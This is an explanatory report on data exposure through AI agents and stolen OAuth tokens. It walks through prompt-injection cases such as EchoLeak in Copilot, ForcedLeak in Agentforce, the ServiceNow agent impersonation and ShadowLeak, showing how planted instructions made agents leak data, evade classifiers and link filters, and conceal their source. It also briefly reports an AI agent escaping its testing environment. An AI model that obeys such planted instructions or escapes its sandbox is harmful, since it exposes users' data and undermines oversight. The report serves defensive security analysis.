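The employee did not have to open the email. When she later asked Copilot a question, its search could return the email along with internal documents. The email contained an instruction to add the most sensitive item in the model's context to the web address of an image. When her browser tried to load the image, the request leaked that item.

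Microsoft had defences at each stage. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection but missed the email because it was worded like a note to a human colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed links written in one particular way. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but an approved Microsoft Teams service fetched other addresses on request and so relayed the secret to the attacker. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot did not cite it as a source.

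Copilot used only data the employee could open, so every access check passed. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the finders' own account, compares the email to an unprivileged program that borrows a privileged program's rights, much as Tymshare's user borrowed the compiler's. Ravia argues that this breaks least privilege, because an email from outside the organisation should have no influence over data from inside it.

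One leak could expose only what was in the model's context, such as the conversation so far and the documents Copilot had fetched for that question, not everything the employee could read. However, the attacker instructed the model to choose the most sensitive part of that context. The researchers also wrote a long email that touched on many office subjects, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions.

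Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral also mention reports that the patches added options for keeping outside communications away from Copilot. They note that using these options makes Copilot less useful. For instance, Ana's invoices come from outside her company, so Copilot could not summarise them with such a setting on.

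*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an email attack on Copilot similar to EchoLeak. Unlike EchoLeak, it required the victim to click a link. A researcher found the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. In 2026 Microsoft published *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, an advisory for another leak in Copilot, which may have a different cause.

### Sinks that were not on the tool list

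Copilot's sink was the browser that displayed its answers. Because Copilot could not send email, a list of its tools would have suggested that it had no sink. Other products also leaked data through software around the agent. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a connector from Anthropic that let agents post to the chat service Slack. Slack fetches any link in a message to show a preview, so when an agent posted a link containing stolen data, Slack delivered the data. Anthropic withdrew the connector instead of repairing it.

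ForcedLeak was a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's system for agents that work with customer records. Companies that use Salesforce can put a form on their website for potential customers, and each submission becomes a record. The security company Noma found that an outsider could hide an instruction in a submission. When an employee later asked the agent about that record, the agent carried out both the employee's request and the hidden instruction, using the employee's access.

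Agentforce restricted where data could go, but its list of trusted domains included one that had expired and that anyone could buy for $5. After the domain was sold, the filter still allowed data to go to it because its name had not changed. A firm that relies on such a list therefore also has to check that each domain still belongs to the same owner.

Costello, writing for AppOmni, described another finding at ServiceNow in which the data never left the company. Costello set up a user who could create support tickets but not read other people's. This user put an instruction in a ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to process the ticket, the agent recruited a more powerful agent, which copied the text of a confidential ticket into the user's own, where the user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

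User scoping was in force here too, but the user was the administrator. Blocking outside addresses would not have helped, because the data went into an ordinary internal record. ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. AppOmni recommends grouping agents into small teams, so that a harmless agent cannot call on a powerful one, and having a person approve each change to a record. That person would be the real administrator, unlike in the impersonation attack.

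### The same message to a thousand people

The EchoLeak email didn't depend on who received it, so an attacker could have sent the same text to everyone in a company, and each person's Copilot would have searched that person's own mail and files. Restricting each Copilot to its user's access would have limited what each leak exposed, but not the number of leaks. ForcedLeak could have spread similarly, since the agent would have run the planted record's instruction with the access of each employee who asked about that record.

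For each recipient of the email, *p* is the probability that the email arrives, the person asks Copilot a question that retrieves it, and the model then follows the instruction. Ravia reports that the attack worked but gives no rate for any of these steps. If it succeeded once against 10% of the imaginary firm's staff and took ten documents each time, the attacker would get at most 1,000 documents, compared with the 197,800 expected if each victim's whole access set had leaked. The loss would grow if the email stayed in people's mailboxes and worked again with later questions.

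The same classifier and link filter protected everyone's Copilot, so an email that got past them for one employee would probably get past them for most. Microsoft's fix closed the path for every customer at once.

None of the published accounts reports that an attacker used either flaw in this way. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which reproduces Microsoft's advisory on EchoLeak, lists that flaw as not exploited, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Kolhe mentions no victims of ForcedLeak. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reports no known exploitation of the impersonation flaw, which AppOmni calls BodySnatcher.

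These statements are less reassuring for attacks that may leave little evidence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's research agent. An email could cause the agent to search a user's Gmail and send what it found to an attacker. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and employer might have had no record of it. In TechInformed's *The BodySnatcher breach that wasn’t*, Costello says that ServiceNow's conversation logs do not show whether someone impersonated the user. An investigator would need other evidence, such as an unfamiliar network address.

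The Instagram thefts, in contrast, were easy to notice. People were locked out of their accounts, and an Obama White House account that had not posted since 2017 began posting political messages. Even so, Meta took more than six weeks to discover the flaw. If the attackers had only read messages through an agent, they might have gone unnoticed for longer. Known cases therefore probably over-represent attacks that victims can see.

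Severity scores measure how bad a flaw could be, not how often attacks happen. They are also a matter of judgement. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short commentary on Ravia's article, Willison (2025) counts a dozen products with similar leaks. This is good evidence that the design is fragile, but it doesn't show how many attacks or victims there have been.

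The exposure that remains after a fix depends on who has to install it. Companies that run ServiceNow on their own machines had to update it themselves, and AppOmni warns that customers may have built the same weaknesses into their own agents. Meta switched off the vulnerable tool, but internal documents seen by Isaac and Tan show that it paused one experiment and left its other support products running.

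### Checking everyone who will see the answer

An agent can also leak data without an attacker if it answers in front of people who lack the user's access. Kolhe takes an example from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. A CFO connects an agent to a Slack channel using her own credentials. A junior analyst in the channel asks for the third-quarter pay budget. The agent checks that the CFO is allowed to read the salary files, reads them, and posts an answer that includes the CEO's salary.

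User scoping would solve part of this problem if the agent used the analyst's permissions instead of the finance chief's. But suppose the finance chief asks the question herself. She may see the salaries, so user scoping allows the answer, and everyone else in the channel reads it. Kolhe argues that the agent should use only data that every recipient may see. In the notation used for total exposure, the permitted records are the intersection

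⋂ *A*(*r*), taken over every recipient *r*

Kolhe wants the system to work this out before the agent retrieves anything, so that the salaries never reach the model.

The rule would also reduce what an attacker can harvest later. Suppose each user has a 1% chance of being compromised, and only three users can read a salary file. The file then has about a 3% chance of leaking. If an agent posts the file's contents in a channel with 200 members, the chance rises to 87%, even though nobody has changed the file's permissions.

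The drawback is that the agent can use fewer records when more people are in the conversation. At the imaginary firm, an agent talking to Ana alone can use 13,000 records. If a teammate joins, it loses Ana's 1,000 private records. If someone from another team joins, it also loses the 2,000 team records, leaving only the 10,000 that everyone in the firm can already read. Shared channels often exist to bring different teams together, so the rule would restrict the agent most where people most want its help.

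A trimmed answer can also mislead. If a manager asks for the total cost of ten projects and somebody in the channel is allowed to see only eight of the budgets, the agent could add up the eight and present the result as the total. To avoid this, it would have to either say that the answer is incomplete, which reveals that restricted budgets exist, or refuse in the channel and reply to the manager privately. Kolhe gives no figures for how many answers the rule would trim or block. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells access controls of this kind.

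Kolhe presents EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and the ServiceNow impersonation as further examples of the same failure, but the rule would not have stopped them if it covered only the people in the conversation. In EchoLeak, the only person in the conversation was an employee who was allowed to see the data. To stop the leak, the system would also have had to treat the server behind an image address as a recipient. In the ServiceNow case, the system would have checked the permissions of the impersonated administrator, who was not in the conversation.

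The rule fits the ServiceNow ticket better. The agent copied the confidential text into a ticket that the low-ranking user could read, so that user was one of the text's recipients. Checking who can read a record before an agent writes to it would have blocked the copy. But a record's readers can change after the check. For example, someone who joins a Slack channel next month may be able to read this month's answers.

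## Thefts of stored OAuth tokens in 2025 and 2026

EchoLeak and ForcedLeak worked by misleading an agent, but a thief who copies tokens from a vendor's store does not need the agent. Between August 2025 and June 2026, thieves used tokens from four vendors (Salesloft, Gainsight, Context AI and Klue) to reach other companies' data. Salesloft's product was an AI chatbot, and Context AI's was a set of office agents. Gainsight and Klue sold more ordinary business software, but their apps held the same kind of OAuth grants that an agent would hold.

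### How the thief reached Drift's tokens

Drift is Salesloft's AI chatbot, which companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales records and support cases. After the theft, Salesloft hired the investigation firm Mandiant, whose findings appear in Salesloft's *Trust Center*.

Between March and June 2025, the attacker got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a source code hosting service. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user, and took secrets from environment variables, the settings a program reads when it runs, which often include passwords. The attacker then entered Drift's systems on Amazon Web Services, a cloud platform, and took the OAuth tokens that linked Drift to its customers' other software.

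In September 2025, the news site CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into GitHub or AWS. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that Salesloft kept deployment secrets in GitHub, so "When GitHub fell, AWS fell with it." Customers' tokens were stored in Salesloft's cloud, so anyone who broke into it could also get into their Salesforce records. SpecterOps suspects that most customers never considered this and simply saw Drift as an approved app.

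The token store was therefore a single point of failure for hundreds of companies. Checking the vendor beforehand did not help much. Sam Curry, security chief at Zscaler, which was one of the victims, told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others.

### Twelve days of access

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of how the thief used the tokens. From 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, the thief exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, then searched it for passwords and for keys to other services. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers" without giving a figure. teiss' *Salesforce revokes Gainsight app tokens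 after detecting unauthorized access attempts* puts the loss at 1.5 billion records from roughly 760 companies, but that total does not appear in Google's or Salesloft's accounts.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, 12 days after the first known misuse. In its notice that day, Salesloft mentioned a "security issue" and asked administrators to reconnect, but did not indicate that anyone had stolen the tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). It also told customers who did not use Salesforce that the issue did not affect them. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thief had taken Drift's mail tokens too, and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised.

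Cloudflare (2025), which runs internet infrastructure, published an unusually detailed record of its own loss:

| Date in August 2025 | What happened at Cloudflare |
|---|---|
| 12 | The thief logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system and lists the kinds of record it holds |
| 13–14 | The thief runs a broad query on support cases, counts accounts and users, and studies how the support team works |
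| 16 | After nearly 48 hours away, the thief counts the support cases |
| 17 | The thief exports the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deletes the export job |
| 20 | Salesloft revokes the tokens |
| 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft tell Cloudflare |

The chance to stop the main export came during the five days when the thief was exploring, which Cloudflare reconstructed from logs the thief failed to erase. Revoking the token on 18 August instead of 20 August would have been too late to protect any of Cloudflare's data.

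The stolen text included correspondence with customers, some of whom had pasted in credentials while asking for help. Cloudflare searched the text and found 104 tokens for its own services. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

### A chatbot that could read every support case

Drift had its own user account in Cloudflare's Salesforce system, and Larsen and colleagues tell other customers to search their logs for the "Drift connection user". At least in these Salesforce connections, the tokens gave the permissions of an account set up for the app, much like a service account, rather than those of an individual salesperson.

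Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors get in touch. This presumably did not require reading the text of every past support case, let alone exporting it in bulk. Scoping Drift's access to that task could have sharply reduced the loss, provided Salesforce itself enforced the limits. Cloudflare now advises companies to give outside apps the minimum access they need and never to connect them through administrator accounts.

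According to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, Zscaler stopped using Drift in July for reasons unrelated to the theft, but left the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. The thief used the token to take customers' contact details, licensing information and the text of some support cases.

### Company records and individual mailboxes

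The same store also held a second kind of grant, because some customers had connected Drift to mailboxes in Google Workspace, Google's office service for companies. On 9 August, the thief used those tokens to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues call a very small number of accounts. They say the thief could reach only accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, and no others in the same company.

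If Ana had connected her mailbox and Ben had not, the thief could have read Ana's mail but not Ben's. User scoping is meant to limit access this way, and it did so even though the thief had the token itself. The Salesforce tokens, by contrast, gave access to records that belonged to the whole company.

The comparison supports user scoping less than it appears to, because the two systems also differ in how they divide data. A mail system is already divided by person before any app connects to it, whereas a sales database exists so that colleagues can share records. If Drift had connected to Salesforce with one salesperson's permissions, it might still have been able to read most of the company's customer accounts.

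The small number of mailboxes may also have little to do with permissions. Google reports one day of mail theft, compared with at least ten days of Salesforce exports, so the thief may have been less interested in mail. Google does not say how many mailboxes customers had connected, so readers cannot calculate what share the thief read. Nor does it report that the thief tried and failed to open an unconnected mailbox.

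One administrator can connect a company's Salesforce system for everyone, but each mailbox needs its own connection. In the Drift case, this protected people who had never connected their mailboxes. If everyone in a company had connected one, a thief who copied the token store could have read everyone's mail. The case is good evidence that a per-user token doesn't open a colleague's account, but it doesn't show that user scoping reduces the loss among people whose tokens are in the store.

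The mail tokens also stayed active longer. Google revoked them only after confirming the theft on 28 August, 19 days after the thief used them and eight days after the Salesforce tokens stopped working.

### Gainsight

Three months later, thieves used tokens from Gainsight, whose software helps companies manage customer relationships. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, reports in its *Cybersecurity Alert* that Salesforce confirmed unauthorised access to customers' data between 23 October and 19 November 2025. Salesforce announced on 20 November that it had revoked the tokens, according to a statement quoted in ITPro's *Salesforce customers face second third-party incident this year with Gainsight breach* (2025). Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms’ Salesforce instances*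 (2025). Gainsight's chief executive knew of "only a handful of customers who had their data affected", as quoted in OpenText Cybersecurity Community's *Gainsight Expands Impacted Customer List Following Salesforce Security Alert* (2025). The counts may differ because investigators did not yet know the full extent of the theft, or because some exposed systems lost no data.

teiss reports that ShinyHunters, an extortion group, claimed to have used secrets from the Drift theft to get into 285 more Salesforce systems. Extortionists gain from exaggeration, so the claim is weak evidence. But it fits what Google saw in August, when the Drift thief was searching the stolen records for credentials.

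### One employee's "Allow All"

In June 2025, Context AI launched an office suite in which AI agents made presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. In March 2026 the company found an intruder in its AWS systems. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, warned one customer, and shut the product down. It didn't learn until 19 April, partly from information provided by another company, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens. Context AI's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) gives no date for revoking the tokens.

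The other company was Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for thousands of developers. Vercel was not a customer of Context AI, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up for the office suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Context AI adds that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access to the company's Google Workspace. A stricter setting could have blocked the grant.

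Vercel (2026) describes what followed:

1. The attacker used the access from Context AI to take over the employee's Google Workspace account.
2. Through the Google account, the attacker got into the employee's Vercel account.
3. From there, the attacker moved into one of Vercel's own environments.
4. The attacker then listed and decrypted environment variables that customers had stored with Vercel.

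Customers can mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading its value later. The attacker got variables without that mark. Vercel calls these "non-sensitive" because of the setting, even if they contain secrets. It told customers to replace any database passwords, keys to other services, and signing keys stored this way. Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers, later found a small number more, and closed the incident on 16 October.

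Neither company explains how a token led to control of the whole Google account. In general, a work account is valuable to a thief because employees use it to sign in to other services, and those services send password resets and login codes to its mailbox. An employee of a hosting company may also be able to reach systems that hold customers' data.

The per-user limit may have worked as designed. The employee had granted the token, and nothing in either account suggests that it opened a colleague's mailbox. The damage still reached people who had never heard of Context AI, because the employee's access led to further access.

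### When the stolen records contain keys

If one of the records in a user's access set *A*(*u*) is a working password, an attacker can use it to reach records outside that set. Start with *A*(*u*), add everything that the credentials in it open, then add everything that the credentials in those new records open, and continue until nothing new appears. Call the result *A*\*(*u*). The attacker's total exposure can then be as large as

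⋃ *A*\*(*u*), taken over every *u* in *K*

User scoping limits only what the attacker can reach at first. In later steps, the attacker uses a different credential, which may belong to an administrator, a program or a customer.

A few such credentials can outweigh everything else. Suppose that 50 of the imaginary firm's 1,000 staff each have, somewhere in their private records, a password for a service account that can read everything. With a 1% chance of compromise for each person, the chance that the attacker gets at least one of the 50 is

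1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39.5%

The expected loss rises from 38,200 records to about 460,000, even though nobody's permissions have changed. Real passwords usually give less access, and many will have expired. But Cloudflare's 104 tokens show that the basic situation is realistic, and that the customer's own customers may lose the most.

The same calculation suggests a fairly cheap defence: finding and removing credentials from mail, tickets and documents before a thief finds them. This would not have helped with Vercel's variables, which exist to store such values for running applications. The useful protection there was the setting that kept a stored value unreadable.

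### Klue and a day of queries

Klue's "Battlecards" help salespeople compete with rival products, and they exchange data with the customer's Salesforce system. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), an attacker used a stolen GitHub access token on 11 June 2026 to add code to the service that connects Klue to its customers' software. The attacker then collected customers' access and refresh tokens from that service. Encrypting the stored tokens would probably not have stopped this, because the service has to decrypt them to use them.

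Accounts of the entry point differ. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) attributes it to a service-account credential. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* reports that Huntress, a security company among the victims, traced it to a long-dormant credential from an abandoned prototype. Both may describe the same GitHub token. CrowdStrike could not establish how the attacker obtained that token.

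FINRA lists nine platforms that customers had connected to Klue, including Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and Zoom. In Salesforce, the attacker used the account that each customer had set up for Klue. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) dates the first activity to 12:56 UTC on 11 June.

*Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft* (McCabe and Feminella, 2026) describes scripts that paged through records for almost 24 hours. In at least one company's system, the attacker sent nearly a thousand queries in 15 minutes. Another extraction lasted over six hours. RH-ISAC's *Icarus Threat Group Claims Salesforce Data Theft in Klue Supply Chain Breach* reports nearly 900 queries identifiable as coming from Python scripts.

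Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per request, according to Datadog Security Labs, so a thousand full responses would hold two million records. The real number was certainly lower because some requests failed. Those requests were for tables that were too large or that the account had no permission to read.

Those refusals are among the few direct signs in these cases that narrower permissions reduced a loss. McCabe and Feminella agree that what the attacker could take depended entirely on how each customer had scoped the connection. The victims' statements are harder to interpret. Huntress told SecurityWeek that it lost business contacts, price quotes and sales messages, but no passwords or data from its security product. Recorded Future, another security company, believed it had lost mainly clients' names and email addresses. Both companies' more sensitive data may have been safe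 simply because they kept it outside Salesforce.

Salesforce noticed suspicious traffic on 12 June and alerted Klue, which disabled the affected service and replaced its OAuth credentials the same morning. According to Datadog Security Labs, credentials for all customers were revoked on 13 June. On 17 June, Salesforce (2026) announced that it had disabled the Battlecards connection. The response took one or two days, compared with 12 for Drift, but the attacker still had about a day to run queries. From 16 June, a group calling itself Icarus sent victims extortion emails with a 48-hour deadline.

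By the time FINRA issued its alert, more than a dozen organisations had confirmed they were affected. *Klue supply chain attack*, published by Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team, names at least 18. One of them, the security company Tanium, had already told customers in August 2025 that thieves had obtained its credentials from Drift, Cyber Daily reported.

A company that connects many apps is more likely to be affected by two thefts. If each vendor has an independent 1% chance a year of losing its tokens (an illustrative figure), a company that uses 20 vendors has an 18.2% chance that at least one of them does, the same figure as for a team record with twenty readers. How much the company loses depends on what it allowed that vendor to read.

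### Other cases up to December 2026

Several incidents later in 2026 also involved stored credentials, but they resemble the Drift theft only in part.

On 31 July, an attacker used an unknown flaw in the cloud service of Metabase, a data analysis company, to query some of the data customers stored there. Cypress (2026), a customer that makes software testing tools, found that the attacker could reach business and account data and, in some cases, tokens. As a precaution, Cypress revoked the GitHub OAuth tokens that people used to sign in to its service, but it reported no theft of those tokens.

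In October, the coding-agent maker OpenCode warned of a breach in its Console. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that the breach may have affected 1.4% of users. A thief could run up bills by using AI models with these keys, but the keys do not grant access to anyone's mail or files. The low percentage shows that a breach at a vendor need not expose every user.

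The Hacker News' *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services* (2026) reports that an "agentic cyberattack" in November exposed the names, password hashes (scrambled forms of passwords) and live tokens of all users of Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. The tokens may have worked only on Chainalysis's own services, in which case the attack did not spread to other companies as the Drift theft did.

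WorkOS, the source of the payroll example, reported in *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) that unauthorised access to an internal tool came from a security researcher whose AI agent had escaped its testing environment.

### The four thefts compared

| | Salesloft Drift | Gainsight | Context AI and Vercel | Klue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Salesloft's GitHub account, then Drift's AWS systems | Secrets from the Drift theft, according to the extortionists | Context AI's AWS systems | A stolen GitHub access token |
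| Whose access the tokens carried | The app's account at each company; for mail, individual users | Gainsight's apps at each company | Individual users | The app's account at each company |
| Scope | Sales and support records; connected mailboxes | Salesforce customer records | "Allow All", for at least one Vercel employee | Different at each company |
| Number affected | Over 700 organisations potentially | Over 200 Salesforce systems potentially | Hundreds of app users potentially; a limited group of Vercel's customers | At least 18 organisations named |
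| First known misuse to revocation | 12 days (Salesforce), 19 days (mail) | About four weeks | No date given | One to two days |
| What the thief took | Bulk company records, some with credentials; mail from very few accounts | Customer data | Environment variables, which could include passwords and keys | Contacts, price quotes, sales messages and other records |

The numbers in the fourth row are not comparable because those for Drift and Gainsight include organisations that may have lost nothing, while the number for Klue covers only organisations that someone has named.

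### What the incident records miss

CyberScoop counted nearly 40 companies that had publicly disclosed being affected by the Drift theft, less than 6% of the 700 that Google considered potentially affected. More than 20 of them sell cybersecurity, and such companies are more likely than most to keep good logs and to feel obliged to publish what they find. Companies in other industries might have told their customers privately or told no one.

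Some victims may not know they were affected. Microsoft reviewed the Drift, Gainsight and Klue thefts in July 2026 and found that the thieves' activity often looked the same as an app's normal traffic, because it came through an approved app with a valid token. Context AI had investigated its break-in with outside help but did not discover the token theft until Vercel came forward. Vercel says the app had hundreds of users at many organisations, yet Vercel is the only victim that either company names.

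Successful containment is even less visible. The Drift thief also tried to use a stolen token on the Salesforce system of the access-control company Okta. The attempts failed because Okta had set that system to accept the token only from approved network addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes how its staff found the attempts in the logs after hearing about the theft. A company with the same protection that never checked its logs would not know that it had stopped anything. Okta also had a commercial reason to publish its account, since it sells another defence against stolen tokens that ties each token to the program it was issued to.

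Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, saw only a short burst of attempts and suspected that a single script had hit every customer at once, while Cloudflare saw five days of exploration. The thief may have tried every token automatically and then spent time on the systems where a token worked. If so, blocking the first attempt also protected a company from the later, more careful work, but left almost no evidence of what had been prevented.

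Nor can the records supply the probability that a vendor loses its token store, because they leave out the vendors that nobody has robbed.

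## Harvests from ordinary user accounts: case histories and counts

A thief who cannot break into a vendor's token store can still harvest data through its users' accounts, by persuading users to install an app or by logging in with passwords they have reused. Each request then stays within what a real user is allowed to do. Regulators have counted the results of two such harvests, from Facebook and from the genetic testing company 23andMe. Both predate current AI agents, but both services limited each account to what its user could see.

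### A quiz that collected its users' friends

In November 2013, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, launched a Facebook app called "thisisyourdigitallife". Users took a personality quiz, often for a small payment, and let the app read their Facebook data. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Facebook, Inc* (2019) explains that an app could at the time also ask a user for access to her friends' data. If she agreed, Facebook gave the app each friend's name, gender, birth date, city and liked pages. Friends could block this by changing their settings in advance, but they could not see which apps other people had installed.

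User scoping would not have prevented this, because the friends had shared these details with the user. The details were therefore in her access set, and she passed that access on to the app.

Kogan's company collected the data for Cambridge Analytica, which profiled voters for political campaigns. Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission*, the US Federal Trade Commission's ruling on the case, reports that half of the survey participants at first refused to share their Facebook data. The app then added a promise not to download names or anything else that could identify participants. The promise was false, because the app took their Facebook user IDs, which lead directly to their profiles.

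Only the app's users had answered the quiz. Kogan used their answers and likes to train an algorithm that estimated personality from likes alone, then applied it to their friends. The friends' scores were not in anyone's access set. Like the tracker attack on statistical databases, the method produced information that none of the records contained, but it gave estimates rather than exact values.

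### The app that kept its old access

In 2009, four years before the app existed, Canada's privacy regulator recommended that Facebook stop giving apps any data about people who had not installed them. Facebook offered a system of permission requests instead, and the regulator dropped the recommendation.

On 30 April 2014, Facebook announced that most apps would lose access to friends' data. The change applied to new apps at once, but existing ones had a year to adapt. A week later, Kogan applied to keep and extend his app's access. Facebook refused the next day because the app did not need the data to work. Facebook applied the test of least privilege correctly, but the refusal left the app's existing access in place. The app ran four waves of surveys that summer and kept receiving friends' data until May 2015.

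Facebook also began to review requests for anything beyond basic profile data. By April 2018 it had rejected 299,175 of 590,827 requests outright and another 28,305 in part. But it let some companies, including Netflix and Spotify, keep access to user data outside the new rules. According to Bereskin & Parr's *Misleading Privacy Claims Results in $9 Million Dollar Penalty for Facebook*, Canada's Competition Bureau found that some developers could still get friends' data until 2018. Facebook later accepted a $5 billion penalty to settle the Federal Trade Commission's charges that it had deceived users about their control over their data.

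### A relative's reused password

23andMe customers send in a DNA sample, and an optional feature called DNA Relatives shows them the profiles of other customers who share some of their DNA. According to the *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, a customer can see either 1,500 or 5,000 relatives, depending on the subscription.

Between April and September 2023, an attacker tried email addresses and passwords stolen from other websites, a technique called credential stuffing. In the first half of May, 9,974 login attempts succeeded and 183,380 failed, a success rate of about one in twenty. The attacker then used automated tools to copy the profiles of the account holders' relatives, which could include names, birth years, locations and ethnic origins.

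The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025) gives final counts of 18,222 accounts entered and 6,984,430 people affected. The company had about 14.9 million customers, so the attacker entered roughly 0.12% of accounts and obtained data on 47% of customers. Under the formula for total exposure, a profile with 1,500 viewers has an 84% chance of leaking if an attacker enters 0.12% of accounts at random. The actual share of customers whose data was obtained was lower, as one would expect if many had never switched on the DNA Relatives feature.

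Securing their own accounts did not protect customers' profiles. About 22% of customers used a second factor or logged in through Google or Apple, and 23andMe told the regulators that the attacker had entered none of these customers' accounts. This evidence is slightly weaker because the company at first left most of these accounts out of its search, thinking they were safe. But the attacker could still take any of these customers' profiles through the account of a distant cousin who had reused a password.

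The per-user limit worked much better for data that customers had not shared. The attacker could reach health reports in 8,217 of the accounts entered. By the company's last count, which the regulators did not verify, the attacker downloaded the raw DNA data of only four people. The attacker also got profiles or health reports from 46 other customers because they had shared them directly with one of the entered accounts. So the attacker got sensitive data on thousands of people and less detailed data on millions. The less detailed data could still do harm. One seller offered to sort it by location and ethnicity for an extra fee.

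23andMe did not recognise the attack until October, when somebody advertised the data on Reddit. In August, someone had messaged the company claiming to hold data on 10 million customers, but its security team dismissed the claim as a hoax. The attacker entered 4,364 more accounts in September. Each successful login used the right password, so the clearest signs of the attack were sharp drops in the site-wide ratio of successful to failed logins in both May and September.

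After confirming the breach, 23andMe reset every customer's password and temporarily disabled some features of DNA Relatives. In November it began requiring a second login step. Customers who download their raw DNA data now have to give their date of birth and wait 48 hours. These measures make accounts harder to enter and protect the most sensitive file, but they don't reduce the number of relatives each account can see, which the ICO still gave as 1,500 or 5,000 in June 2025. Facebook, by contrast, had reduced what each user could share with an app.

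### People exposed per account

The reported size of each harvest varies by source. *ICO fines bankrupt 23andMe £2.3m for massive privacy breach* (White, 2025) gives the widely repeated figures of around 14,000 accounts and nearly 6.9 million people. This lower account count is close to the 14,338 accounts that the attacker entered in the two busiest periods, so it may leave out accounts entered at other times.

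| Harvest and source of the figures | Accounts | People exposed | People per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, highest US count of app users with Facebook's own count of friends | 270,000 | 87 million | about 320 |
| Facebook, Canadian regulator | 300,000 | 87 million | 290 |
| Facebook, US Federal Trade Commission | 250,000–270,000 | 50–65 million | 185–260 |
| 23andMe, press | 14,000 | 6.9 million | about 490 |
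| 23andMe, Canadian and British regulators | 18,222 | 6,984,430 | 383 |

The 87 million figure is the number of people whose data Facebook may have disclosed, while the Federal Trade Commission counted what the app harvested from its American users and their friends.

Multiplying any of these ratios by a number of compromised workplace agents would be a mistake, partly because the ratio falls as the attacker enters more accounts, since their access overlaps. A single 23andMe account could show at least 1,500 relatives, about four times the average of 383. In the imaginary firm, one victim exposes 13,000 records, but ten victims expose about 3,800 each and a hundred expose about 2,000 each.

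The ratio also depends on the geographic area counted. Facebook identified 272 of the app's users in Canada and 622,000 affected Canadians, or nearly 2,300 per user. Many of those Canadians presumably had friends abroad who installed the app. Nobody on Prince Edward Island installed it, but the app may have received data on 2,818 people there.

Sharing at work also follows a different pattern. Colleagues in one team can open much the same files, whereas each person has a different circle of friends and genetic relatives, so a new personal account usually exposes data about some new people. The two harvests took mostly a few standard details about each person, while one work mailbox may hold years of correspondence with a handful of people, and one sales database may list millions. A firm that wants its own figure has to count the records that each employee and each connected app can open.

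### Login sessions in a free sample

As more services require a second factor, thieves have more reason to steal session tokens instead of passwords. A browser presents a session token to show that its user has already logged in, so a thief with the token can often skip both the password and the second factor. Infostealer malware copies these tokens from infected computers, and criminals sell them in bulk.

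Okta studied one collection released free on Telegram on 2 August 2026. Sellers give away such samples to attract paying customers. This one covered 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta searched the files for patterns typical of login tokens and counted the tokens that had not expired by the day of release.

| Provider | Machines | Different tokens | Unexpired | Share unexpired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
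| Google | 4,144 | 9,829 | 9,213 | 94% |
| Microsoft | 1,753 | 2,491 | 1,763 | 71% |
| Anthropic | 404 | 561 | 164 | 29% |
| Amazon | 245 | 349 | 254 | 73% |
| Gamma | 154 | 160 | 131 | 82% |
| Notion | 86 | 90 | 79 | 88% |
| Character.ai | 34 | 38 | 31 | 82% |
| Cursor | 26 | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| Poe | 26 | 28 | 25 | 89% |
| Pika AI | 20 | 20 | 17 | 85% |

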